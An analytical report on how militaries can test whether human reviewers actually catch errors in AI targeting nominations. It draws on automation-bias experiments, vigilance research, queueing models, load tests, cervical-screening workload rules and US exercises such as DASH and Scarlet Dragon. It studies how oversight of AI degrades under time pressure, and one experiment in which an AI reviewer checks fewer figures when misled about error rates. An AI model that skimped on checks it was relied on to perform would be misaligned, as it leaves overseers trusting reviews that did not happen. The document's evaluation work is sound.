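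The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Even a plain device that gave its verdicts in a text box got people to reverse their decisions 65.1 percent of the time. This matters because a targeting platform looks far more like a text box than a humanoid. Participants were somewhat more resistant to advice to harm people, switching less readily from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

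These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 3.9 percent from West Point, because Holbrook and colleagues count only disagreements. On the rough estimate above, the comparable figure for cadets who had first answered correctly is about 10 percent, which still leaves a very large gap. Military training may explain part of it, but the tasks also differed. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. These participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them.

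If reviewers' chance to check the machine's output explains much of the gap, automation bias should be worse for systems like Lavender, whose scores are harder to check, than for image recognition. This is an inference from two experiments that differed in many ways, but evaluators can test it by giving the same reviewers files from both kinds of system. Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military procedures and call for tests with military and police personnel.

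### Officers, trainees and a replica targeting system

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where expected collateral damage was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias.

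The experiment is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine, but weaker evidence about whether they catch its mistakes. It compared approvals by source, and a reviewer can trust software less than a human colleague and still approve far too many of its false nominations. A lower approval rate also does not prove aversion in the strict sense, which means rejecting advice that deserved to be followed. It may be sensible to hold an algorithm to a higher standard when a strike would kill many civilians. Shereshevsky cautions that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

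Trainee officers in an Australian experiment seem to have mostly ignored labels like those produced by image-recognition software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainees to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each trainee watched 12 filmed scenes, each about 20 seconds long, and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. The labels were correct in some scenes, incorrect in others and absent from the rest. They made no statistically significant difference to the decisions.

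Trainees made many mistakes that correct labels could have prevented. In one set of scenes, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. At the higher video resolution, the published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly in roughly nine out of ten rifle scenes but only three out of ten camera scenes. So the machine's labels, right or wrong, had little effect on how well these trainees decided. But with 81 people and four separate analyses, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also warned participants in the briefing that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them altogether.

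*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers' opinions at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a fictional war and rated their trust in it on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the technology's stated precision from the lowest level to the highest increased average trust by 0.11. Making it fully autonomous reduced trust by 0.09 compared with keeping some human control, and raising civilian casualties from the lowest level to the highest reduced it by 0.31.

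The officers in Lushenko's survey didn't have to find any errors, so the survey can't show how they would review a nomination. It does show that a system's stated precision is among the evidence most likely to persuade them. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent before a system could strike without a human to hold accountable. An officer who applied that standard to precision measured on a balanced test set would be badly misled.

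### Time pressure, long shifts and rare errors

None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined a time limit with a more obscured picture, and they always came second, when participants were more practised and perhaps more tired. The increase was about 4 points when the adviser was human, so people under strain appear to rely more on advice from either source. Horowitz and Kahn did not test time limits separately because they considered it established by earlier research that time limits increase automation bias.

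Evaluators can isolate the effect of time pressure by giving the same reviewers two matched sets of files, one at 120 seconds per file and the other at 45. Half of the reviewers start with the slower pace, and everything else stays the same. If reviewers approve 10 percent of false nominations at the slower pace and 40 percent at the faster one, the time limit caused the difference.

*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes the classic experiment on long monitoring, which studied a problem that wartime radar operators had raised. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. The task was artificial and far duller than reviewing targets, which requires constant decisions, so a force could not adopt half an hour as a limit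 for its reviewers. But the early decline is a good reason to distrust results from a 12-minute survey. Evaluators should put equally difficult seeded errors in the first and last hours of a normal shift and compare the catch rates.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. The best-known evidence is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), in which civilian volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that simulated X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

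Part of the reason may be that people sensibly adjust their judgments to how often they expect errors. Suppose a file contains an oddity that is four times as common in false nominations as in correct ones. If half of all nominations are false, the oddity raises the odds that this one is false from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent. If only 5 percent are false, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or 17 percent. A reviewer who rejects whatever is more likely false than correct will reject the file in the first case and approve it in the second, despite noticing the oddity both times. That is the wrong rule for targeting, because a 17 percent chance that someone is a civilian is surely the kind of doubt Article 50 covers. A test should check whether reviewers still apply the force's threshold for doubt after a hundred correct nominations in a row.

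Habit also causes some misses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared. This suggests that people had pressed the usual key too soon. Wolfe's group later found that with luggage-like pictures, many misses remained even when people could make corrections. An undo button may therefore help reviewers who click too fast, but not those who never saw the problem, and it is useless once the platform has sent the fire order.

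A more accurate model could make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts false nominations from 100 to 40 in every 2,000, but reviewers who used to approve 20 percent of the false ones now approve 50 percent. The same number of false nominations, 20, would still reach the commander.

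In both the West Point and the robot experiments, about half the advice was wrong, a rate no force would accept from a real system. If people are less watchful when errors are rare, both experiments probably underestimate how many errors reviewers would miss in operational use. But testing at a realistic rate, such as 2 percent, takes 5,000 files to present 100 seeded errors. Evaluators can use fewer files by running the test at two higher rates, such as 20 and 5 percent. If the catch rate is clearly lower at 5 percent, they should expect it to be lower still in operations, and should not report the 20 percent result as a forecast.

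### What training, explanations and answering first can change

Warning people that the machine makes mistakes is the simplest remedy, but on the evidence so far it is unreliable. The Australian trainees received such a warning and may have paid too little attention to the labels as a result. Holbrook's robot told people it could make mistakes, and most still deferred to it.

Training is more promising, but none of these studies isolated its effect. West Point cadets take courses on using AI, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. They also differed from the civilians in skill, motivation and having chosen a military career, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove training was the cause. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason for caution about short courses. If people follow that curve as they learn, an introductory course could move a complete beginner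 from the 20 percent group to the 25 percent group. But the curve compares different people at one moment, so it doesn't show how any one person changes. A force could measure a course's effect by randomly assigning reviewers to take it now or in three months, and testing both groups in between.

Experienced reviewers may be good at spotting a system's bad advice yet miss problems it doesn't flag, because they have grown used to waiting for an alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a radiology study in which less experienced readers of mammograms were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. In an aviation study, however, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The main military experiments measured only responses to advice or labels that people could see, so a force that used those results to choose its reviewers might pick the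 people most likely to overlook an unmarked school.

Explanations clearly change people's behavior, but it is less clear that they improve it. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. A study published by the National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, although people who considered themselves experts were reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. But Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

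Evaluators can find out whether a particular system's explanations help reviewers catch its mistakes by attaching explanations to seeded false nominations as well as to correct ones. Suppose that without explanations, reviewers approve 75 percent of the correct nominations and 15 percent of the false ones. If explanations change these figures to 90 and 8 percent, they help reviewers tell the two apart. If the figures become 90 and 30 percent, the explanations just make reviewers more likely to approve both kinds. The second outcome is a danger with language models, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

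The remaining remedy is to make people think before they see the advice, or to show it only when they ask. Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying both. They cite an experiment by Buçinca's team in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. Romeo and Conti's review also favours designs that make users check the output for themselves.

But Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of them still dropped it when the robot disagreed. Committing first isn't enough when people have no way to check who is right. It may still help, but neither the robot experiments nor the West Point one tested this, because nobody in them saw the advice first. A force should compare reviewers who commit first with reviewers who see the advice first, giving both groups the same total time per file, since a reviewer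 with 45 seconds who has to form his own view first may have only 15 left for the recommendation.

A second person could also settle disagreements between the reviewer and the system. The first reviewer judges the file without seeing the system's recommendation, so they can't defer to it. If they disagree, the second person gets the evidence and both conclusions without being told which came from the system. This takes extra staff time on every disputed file, and it doesn't catch errors that the reviewer and the system share, such as those caused by an old map that both rely on.

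## Testing at the speed and volume of real operations

In a busy campaign, reviewers may not have enough time to check every nomination once, let alone give each disputed file a second review. The model in the earlier base-rate example screened 10,000 objects and produced 925 nominations, of which 450 were correct and 475 false. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 154 reviewer-hours, or 20 people working one eight-hour shift each. At 20 seconds each, one person finishes in a little over five hours. A force that gives the whole list to one reviewer for one shift limits checks to an average of 31 seconds each, even if no written policy sets that limit.

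Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Otherwise, some items get no review or all of them get less time than they need. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can leave an examiner with fewer hours for each application. After such promotions, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

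### How a queue builds up

Twenty people is an underestimate, because nominations don't arrive evenly. A simple model of one reviewer shows why. In the model, nominations arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and the reviewer takes them in order without resting or skipping any. Checks take ten minutes on average, so the reviewer can do six an hour, but their length varies at random, with most shorter than average and a few much longer.

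If five nominations arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to completion is one hour. At 5.8 an hour, it is five hours. At six or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate continues.

The figures come from a standard formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to people who review AI output:

average wait = average check × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2

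Here *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on checks, and *v* measures how much the checks vary in length, from 0 if they all take equally long to 1 in this model. With five arrivals an hour, *u* is 5/6, so the wait averages 50 minutes and the check another ten. If every check took exactly ten minutes, the average wait would be 25 minutes.

The formula gives a long-run average. If a reviewer starts with an empty queue and receives 5.8 nominations an hour, the delay would take weeks of unbroken work to reach the full five hours, so a one-hour trial at that rate would not reveal it. Nominations in a war probably come in bursts, which would make waits longer than the formula predicts.

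AI assistance can lengthen a queue even if it shortens the average task. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a manual task takes an average of 60 minutes of human time and an AI-assisted task takes 51, but a few AI-assisted tasks go wrong and take far longer. If one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of about 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. Evaluators therefore need to measure the spread of review times as well as the average.

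A mobile launcher won't stay in place for five hours, so reviewers shorten their checks, approve files in batches or drop cases. Even diligent reviewers may do this. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who weighs the harm from an error against the delay that each check causes for everything behind it. This reviewer checks only files whose risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as the queue gets longer. In their numerical example, the threshold rises from 11 to 33 percent as risky files become more common and the queue grows. A file with a 25 percent chance of being wrong therefore gets a check in the calm period but not in the busy one. The model predicts that scrutiny will be weakest when the risk is highest, though this is a calculation and not an observation of real reviewers.

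Some reviewers may never finish the queue of targets. A source quoted in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) said of Lavender that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting.

### What haste does to the approved list

The effect on approvals depends on both the model and the reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers accept 95 percent of the 450 correct nominations and reject 80 percent of the 475 false ones. They approve about 428 correct nominations and 95 false ones, so 18 percent of approvals are wrong. If haste cuts the rejection rate for false nominations to 40 percent, they approve 285 of them, and 40 percent of approvals are wrong even with the same model.

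Total approvals also rise, from 523 to 713. A headquarters that tracks only approvals per day would see a 36 percent gain in productivity.

How much time reviewers can lose before this happens depends on how quickly they find errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a curve from search theory in which each extra minute of review finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. The table applies that curve to the 925 nominations, assuming that a ten-minute check catches 80 percent of the false ones and that reviewers accept 95 percent of the correct ones however fast they work.

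| Time per check | Reviewer-hours | False nominations rejected | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 154 | 80% | 18% |
| 3 minutes 10 seconds | 49 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 minutes | 31 | 28% | 45% |
| 45 seconds | 12 | 11% | 50% |
| 20 seconds | 5 | 5% | 51% |

In the last row, the review achieves almost nothing, because 51 percent of the nominations were false before anyone looked at them.

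Real reviewers won't follow this curve exactly. They may need only two seconds to spot a swimming pool labelled as a launcher, in which case the bottom rows would overstate how many errors they miss. The top row may understate how many they miss when nothing in the file reveals the error, as with an outdated description of a building. Bartolucci and Vivo's version of the curve includes a minimum error rate that review can't reduce. A force has to measure its own curve, and it may find that some kinds of target need ten minutes of review and others one.

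Adding a second AI to clear the queue creates a similar problem. Lijo had an AI reviewer check the figures in short business briefs written by another AI. When the reviewer was told that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This gives a force good reason to test AI reviewers with seeded errors too, although the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

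Military writing often treats speed as the main result. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls time the most compelling measure of AI performance in targeting. The Pentagon has reported that new tools, including a layer of civilian data for Maven, cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise, which would reduce a ten-minute task to 18 seconds. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy, and that nobody has independently verified the figure. The gain could still be valuable if the software does the searching and leaves people more time to judge what it finds. Evaluators can check this by recording whether people use the saved time to review more carefully or to process more targets.

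### A precedent from cancer screening

Medical laboratories have tested how workload affects people who check a machine's selections. In cervical screening, an imaging machine scans each slide and picks out 10 or 22 small areas, depending on the model. A technologist looks at those areas and examines the whole slide if anything seems abnormal. US rules limited manual screening to 100 slides a day. When the Food and Drug Administration approved the first of these machines in 2003, it raised the limit to 200, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

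The pathologist Elsheikh (2015) points out that no technologist in the approval trials had screened slides at the highest rates for a full day. In their studies, the manufacturers had extrapolated from hourly rates, which left out fatigue, breaks and the time spent entering results into a computer.

In each of two later studies, one led by Elsheikh, three technologists raised their workload in three phases. Above 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each area, examined fewer whole slides and missed a larger share of abnormalities. Elsheikh and a colleague also reviewed earlier studies of one of the machines and found that it helped people find more serious lesions at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not at higher rates. In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per technologist, counting slides that got only the quick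 look as half, and that nobody screen for more than seven hours.

Six technologists are a small sample, and because workload only increased as the studies progressed, its effect is hard to separate from boredom or growing familiarity. Reading cells also differs from judging whether someone belongs to an armed group. But the arrangement is similar to a targeting cell's, in that software selects and a person quickly decides whether to look further.

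### Running a load test

A load test raises the number of nominations per hour and records how performance changes. US test policy already calls for most parts of such a test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to measure an AI system's accuracy, its response time, how much work it can handle and whether users notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The manual does not cover generative AI, including language models like those in Maven. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* advises stressing a system to at least the limits of its planned use, and sometimes beyond. A load test has to take all these measurements at each nomination rate, because a system that is accurate at five nominations an hour may not be accurate at 80, even if it can process that many.

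Before the test, the force writes down its requirement, for example that reviewers reject at least 80 percent of false nominations throughout a shift. It should also set a minimum for how many correct nominations reviewers accept and a deadline after which a nomination is too old to use.

Evaluators then hold the staffing, software version, model threshold and information in the files constant, and change only the arrival rate. They test rates in steps, from one that reviewers find comfortable to somewhat above the planned wartime rate. Nominations should arrive at irregular intervals, because bunching causes much of the delay. Different teams should get the rates in different orders, to avoid the weakness in the screening studies.

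The share of seeded errors should match the share of false nominations expected in the theatre. In the running example that share is about half, but at the strictest model setting it would be 19 in 219, or about 9 percent. At five files an hour, a seven-hour shift would then include only about three seeded errors, so slow steps must be tested over many more shifts than fast ones.

The software logs how long each file waited, how long a reviewer had it open, which evidence the reviewer looked at and what the reviewer decided. The logs should also show batch approvals, files approved unopened and cases that expired in the queue. This detail is easy to leave out. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) notes that nobody recorded the time spent on each slide in the workload studies for the cervical screening machines.

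Each step runs for a full shift with normal breaks and other duties. The next table shows invented results for one reviewer.

| Arrivals per hour | Typical check | Approved without opening the evidence | False nominations rejected, first hour | False nominations rejected, last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 minutes | 0% | 83% | 82% |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 0% | 82% | 81% |
| 6 | 9 minutes | 2% | 81% | 74% |
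| 12 | 4 minutes | 11% | 50% | 41% |
| 30 | 90 seconds | 35% | 24% | 17% |

This reviewer meets the 80 percent requirement at five an hour but not at six. In a one-hour test, the reviewer would have met it at six as well.

Evaluators should log review times at every desk, because the desk with the least capacity limits the whole workflow. If two legal advisers, each working an eight-hour shift, split the 523 nominations that reviewers approved, they have about 1 minute 50 seconds for each file, compared with the reviewers' ten minutes.

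### Setting a maximum operating rate

The maximum operating rate is the highest rate that meets the requirement for a whole shift, preferably reduced by a margin for conditions worse than the test. A person who reviews five files an hour for seven hours can handle 35 files, so the 925 nominations need 27 people rather than the 20 given by simple division. The 1,000 decisions an hour that the Army hopes for would take 200 reviewers at this rate.

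If a force has only 13 reviewers, it can raise the model's threshold. At the strict setting in the earlier example, the model makes 445 nominations, of which 95 are false. With the same ten-minute checks, reviewers would approve about 333 correct nominations and 19 false ones, so about 5 percent of approvals would be wrong instead of 18 percent. The approved list would also contain about 95 fewer real targets. The actual result may be somewhat worse, because false nominations that pass a strict threshold probably look more like targets, and reviewers may approve them more often.

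Another option is to hold nominations that exceed what reviewers can handle. Naito proposes capping how much work is admitted for review in fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit and the institution can't control the volume. A cap should be easier for a targeting cell to impose, since the force decides how many nominations its software makes. The platform can release new nominations only as reviewers finish old ones, and move the nomination of a launcher that is about to fire to the front of the queue. Nominations stay unapproved while they wait, and expire if they get too old.

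Targeting cells could copy several workload rules from cervical screening. US regulators count a quick look at a slide as 2.4 minutes, a full examination as 4.8 and both together as 7.2, against a working day of 480 minutes. A targeting cell could similarly count a person in a house as several times the work of a fixed radar site, using times from the load test. In August 2026 the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed cutting the daily limit from 100 slides to 80 and counting only hours spent examining slides, so someone who examines slides for four hours could do 40. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains that supervisors also set each technologist's own maximum based on their performance and reassess it every six months. Federal rules forbid laboratories to treat the limit as a performance target, and a force should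 adopt the same rule, because a commander under pressure could easily treat a maximum of 35 as a quota.

A tested rate holds only for the configuration in the test. A new language model, a redesigned screen or a less experienced team can change how fast people find errors, so after any of these changes evaluators should repeat at least a shorter version of the test near the old limit.

A fixed minimum time is simpler. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming munitions. The figure rests largely on research into how fast drivers regain awareness when they take over from an automated car. Such a rule is easy to enforce and would prevent instant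 approvals, but a reviewer could obey it while approving 720 targets an hour. The proposal lets commanders require more than five seconds, and they can use a load test to decide how much more.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force may not use a lack of time as an excuse if it created the time pressure itself. A load test is relevant here because it gives the force its own figures for how many more false nominations its reviewers would approve if it exceeded the tested rate.

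### When seconds follow days of analysis

Defenders of fast approval can fairly object that the last step is the wrong one to time. If analysts have spent two days studying an air-defence site, an officer who approves the strike in 45 seconds may only be confirming that nothing has changed. The 72-hour cycle for planned US air strikes leaves time for such work. The table of check times doesn't apply when several people study the evidence before the final reviewer sees it.

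But the earlier work may be shrinking as well. In a March 2026 post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. Evaluators can check whether the analysis took place for each target by measuring total scrutiny.

Evaluators draw a random sample of approved targets, say 200, and trace each one back through the logs. For each target, they add up the minutes that people spent examining evidence about what it was and whether it was lawful to attack. They exclude time spent choosing aircraft or formatting slides, and time when a file was open on an unattended screen. They record separately who looked at original evidence and who only read a summary.

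Evaluators should report the distribution of analysis time across targets, because an average hides the targets that got almost none. If 90 of 100 targets had two hours of analysis and ten had only the final 45 seconds, the average is 108 minutes. Those ten are the main concern, and they are likely to be the targets that software found during the campaign. Evaluators should report the times for the lowest tenth, and report targets planned in advance separately from those found that day.

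The time spent on review doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch, so evaluators need to measure both. They can seed errors at the start of the workflow and count how many survive every step. Defenders of a short final check say it is there to catch changes that happen after the analysts have finished. Evaluators should test it by introducing such changes, such as a family moving into the building. If the officer catches 90 percent of them in 45 seconds, the short check is adequate for that purpose.

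The analysis behind a prepared target list also becomes outdated as sites change. Even a perfect description of the Minab compound from 2012 would have been wrong by 2016. If 1 percent of listed sites change use each year, almost 10 percent will have changed after ten years. Evaluators should therefore count only time spent examining evidence recent enough to show the site's present use, and report the age of the newest observation alongside that time.

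A force can do much of this checking before a war, when reviews are less urgent. If it keeps a list of 10,000 fixed sites and spends ten minutes checking each one against new images every 90 days, the work takes about 18.5 hours a day, or three people on eight-hour shifts. If it left the checks until the first day of a campaign that strikes 1,000 of those sites, they would take 167 hours that day, on top of the time needed to review everything the software nominates once the fighting starts.

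## Running realistic trials and deciding how many cases are enough

A force can also rehearse the whole targeting workflow in peacetime, with full teams working against a simulated enemy. US forces have tried AI tools in a series of such exercises and published some of the results, mostly on speed and the number of options produced. Those results include no score for harm to simulated civilians and no count of how many of the software's mistakes the staff caught.

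### Twenty people against two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In these exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco reports that the 2003 cell has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. CSET, which published Probasco's study, says in a summary that the corps matched the cell's "artillery firing efficiency".

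This comparison is between an exercise and a war fought some 20 years earlier, not between two teams working through the same scenario. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers' progress by how efficient targeting became. This efficiency can improve while the share of wrong targets stays the same or rises.

It is also unclear how much of the saving in staff came from AI. Probasco writes that without Maven, staff do the work manually, from collecting data to getting permission to fire. Putting those steps on one platform would reduce the number of staff needed even if no algorithm labelled a picture. To separate the two effects, evaluators need a team that uses the same platform with its AI functions switched off.

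The 20 people were not typical users either. The corps improved the software in 90-day cycles, with developers working alongside the soldiers. More than 100,000 people now use it, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and very few of them can have helped to build it.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force runs a more systematic series of trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round, software teams from companies and the Air Force write AI tools for part of directing a battle, and military staff try them in simulated combat.

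In the first round, in spring 2025, US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force reported that decisions came seven times faster and that staff produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The software made about as many errors as people did. But everyone did the unassisted run first, so practice may explain part of the gain. If half the staff had started with the AI, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the AI.

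DASH 2, in July 2025, tested tools that choose a weapon for an already identified target, so it could not show whether the target was lawful. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account, reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 45 seconds on each solution would need 75 hours to read 6,000. The tools ranked their solutions and officers would look only at the first few, so the most useful measure is how often the top-ranked solutions work.

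One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. The published figure doesn't separate top-ranked solutions from the rest. The Air Force has not said whether this vendor was one of the two with 6,000 solutions. If it was, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem were unusable.

Officials have also given very different figures for speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, also on that team, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and people produced three in about 16 minutes. By his figures, the software finished a set of plans 120 times faster and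 produced 400 times as many plans per minute. None of these three multiples includes the time a person then needs to check the plans.

The general also said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he called the errors subtle. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. Captain Steven Mohan, who took part, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. These reports are compatible with the official finding that software and people made errors at similar rates, since people also produce plans that don't work. Errors like the infrared one are good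 candidates for evaluators to seed in trials, because a hurried officer could easily approve the weapon without checking the cloud.

### The 97 percent tool and the 48 percent humans

DASH 3 produced the best result for AI so far, in September 2025. The task was to plan whole operations, including routes, refuelling and support from other units. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People met that standard with 48 percent of their plans and typically took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged the plans itself and has not said whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

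Ohlund listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staff also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Both sides received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the company with the best tool had reworked all of it into a form its software could process.

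People forgot or misremembered what they had read, but the best tools did not, and that advantage would be just as useful in a war. However, the 48 percent figure comes from people doing an unfamiliar job, so a force shouldn't use it to predict how its experienced planners would compare with the tools.

The 97 percent is also the best score among seven software teams. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with a 90 percent chance that each plan was viable, and each tool produced 30 plans. The highest of the seven scores would then be about 97 percent on average. Even 90 percent would be far better than 48, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A buyer should still ask for the number of plans and the other six scores. A second round with only the winning tool would remove the effect of luck in choosing it.

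The simulation used in DASH 3 could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. If a tool ignored cloud when choosing a weapon, the error might therefore have gone unnoticed.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in one workflow. The first proposed what to do about a target, the second chose a weapon, and the third planned the operation. If three linked tools each give a usable result 97 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and go uncorrected, the whole chain gives a usable result 91 percent of the time. If each tool's rate is 90 percent, the chain's rate is 73 percent.

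Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes an officer whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the tool, the team completed five or six in about the same time. By then the team had also had a week's practice, and developers sitting behind the operators had spent the week adjusting the tools in response to their comments. The operators were also the evaluators, so they were judging software they had helped shape. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

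Another round in July 2026 compared baseline runs with runs that used the vendors' tools, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during play, which makes it closer to a realistic trial. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that vendors and operators could see measurements from each run in real time. This helps developers improve a tool quickly, but it also lets them tune it to whatever the organisers are measuring. The Air Force published no accuracy figures for this round.

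### The 97 percent time saving

The reported 97 percent cut in the time needed to validate civilian information comes from the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says the centre built an AI assistant from its guidance on civilian harm and then worked with a company to connect it to Maven. Civil affairs staff used this pilot version in the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise.

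The comparison was apparently with the same staff's usual timeline, and the source is the organisation that built the tool. The report omits both timelines, the number of items checked, and how many of them the staff got right. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) says the saving was in producing civilian assessments, which sounds like a much bigger job than validating information.

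An assistant could produce the same 97 percent by searching recent sources and finding in seconds the clinic that a person would have found in an hour, or by repeating what the database already contains and having staff accept it. Evaluators could tell which is happening in a few days. They would take 500 entries from a test database, list 50 known clinics among them as warehouses, and have one group of staff check the entries with the assistant and another group check them without it. If both groups find 45 of the 50, the saving is real, but if the assisted group finds 10, its members have mostly stopped checking.

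The centre says the saving freed staff for other tasks. But its staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by that autumn, so the Pentagon may use such tools to replace human checks rather than add to them. The same annual report describes the unrealistic representation of civilians as a "ubiquitous gap" in exercises. If Scarlet Dragon had that gap, the assistant's task was easier than it would be in a real city.

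### How good do people have to be?

Supporters of AI tools argue that evaluators should compare them with fallible people, since people are the alternative. This argument is correct but incomplete. People working from old maps mistakenly chose the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target. If 10 percent of the targets that unassisted staff approve are unlawful, and an AI tool would cut that to 5 percent, a force that rejects the tool because it isn't perfect will kill more civilians.

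AI may also notice civilians whom people miss. A Palantir engineer makes this case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* for one of the company's targeting applications, which can scan data for signs of civilians passing through an area. Users then confirm or reject what it finds. A trial could test the vendor's claim directly.

Existing practice isn't safe enough to be the default either. The United States has accepted that two of its 2025 strikes in Yemen killed 80 and 68 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). These strikes don't show how people perform without AI, however, because Central Command already had Maven. A force that wants a human-only baseline will have to create one in a trial, and soon, while it still has staff who can work without the software.

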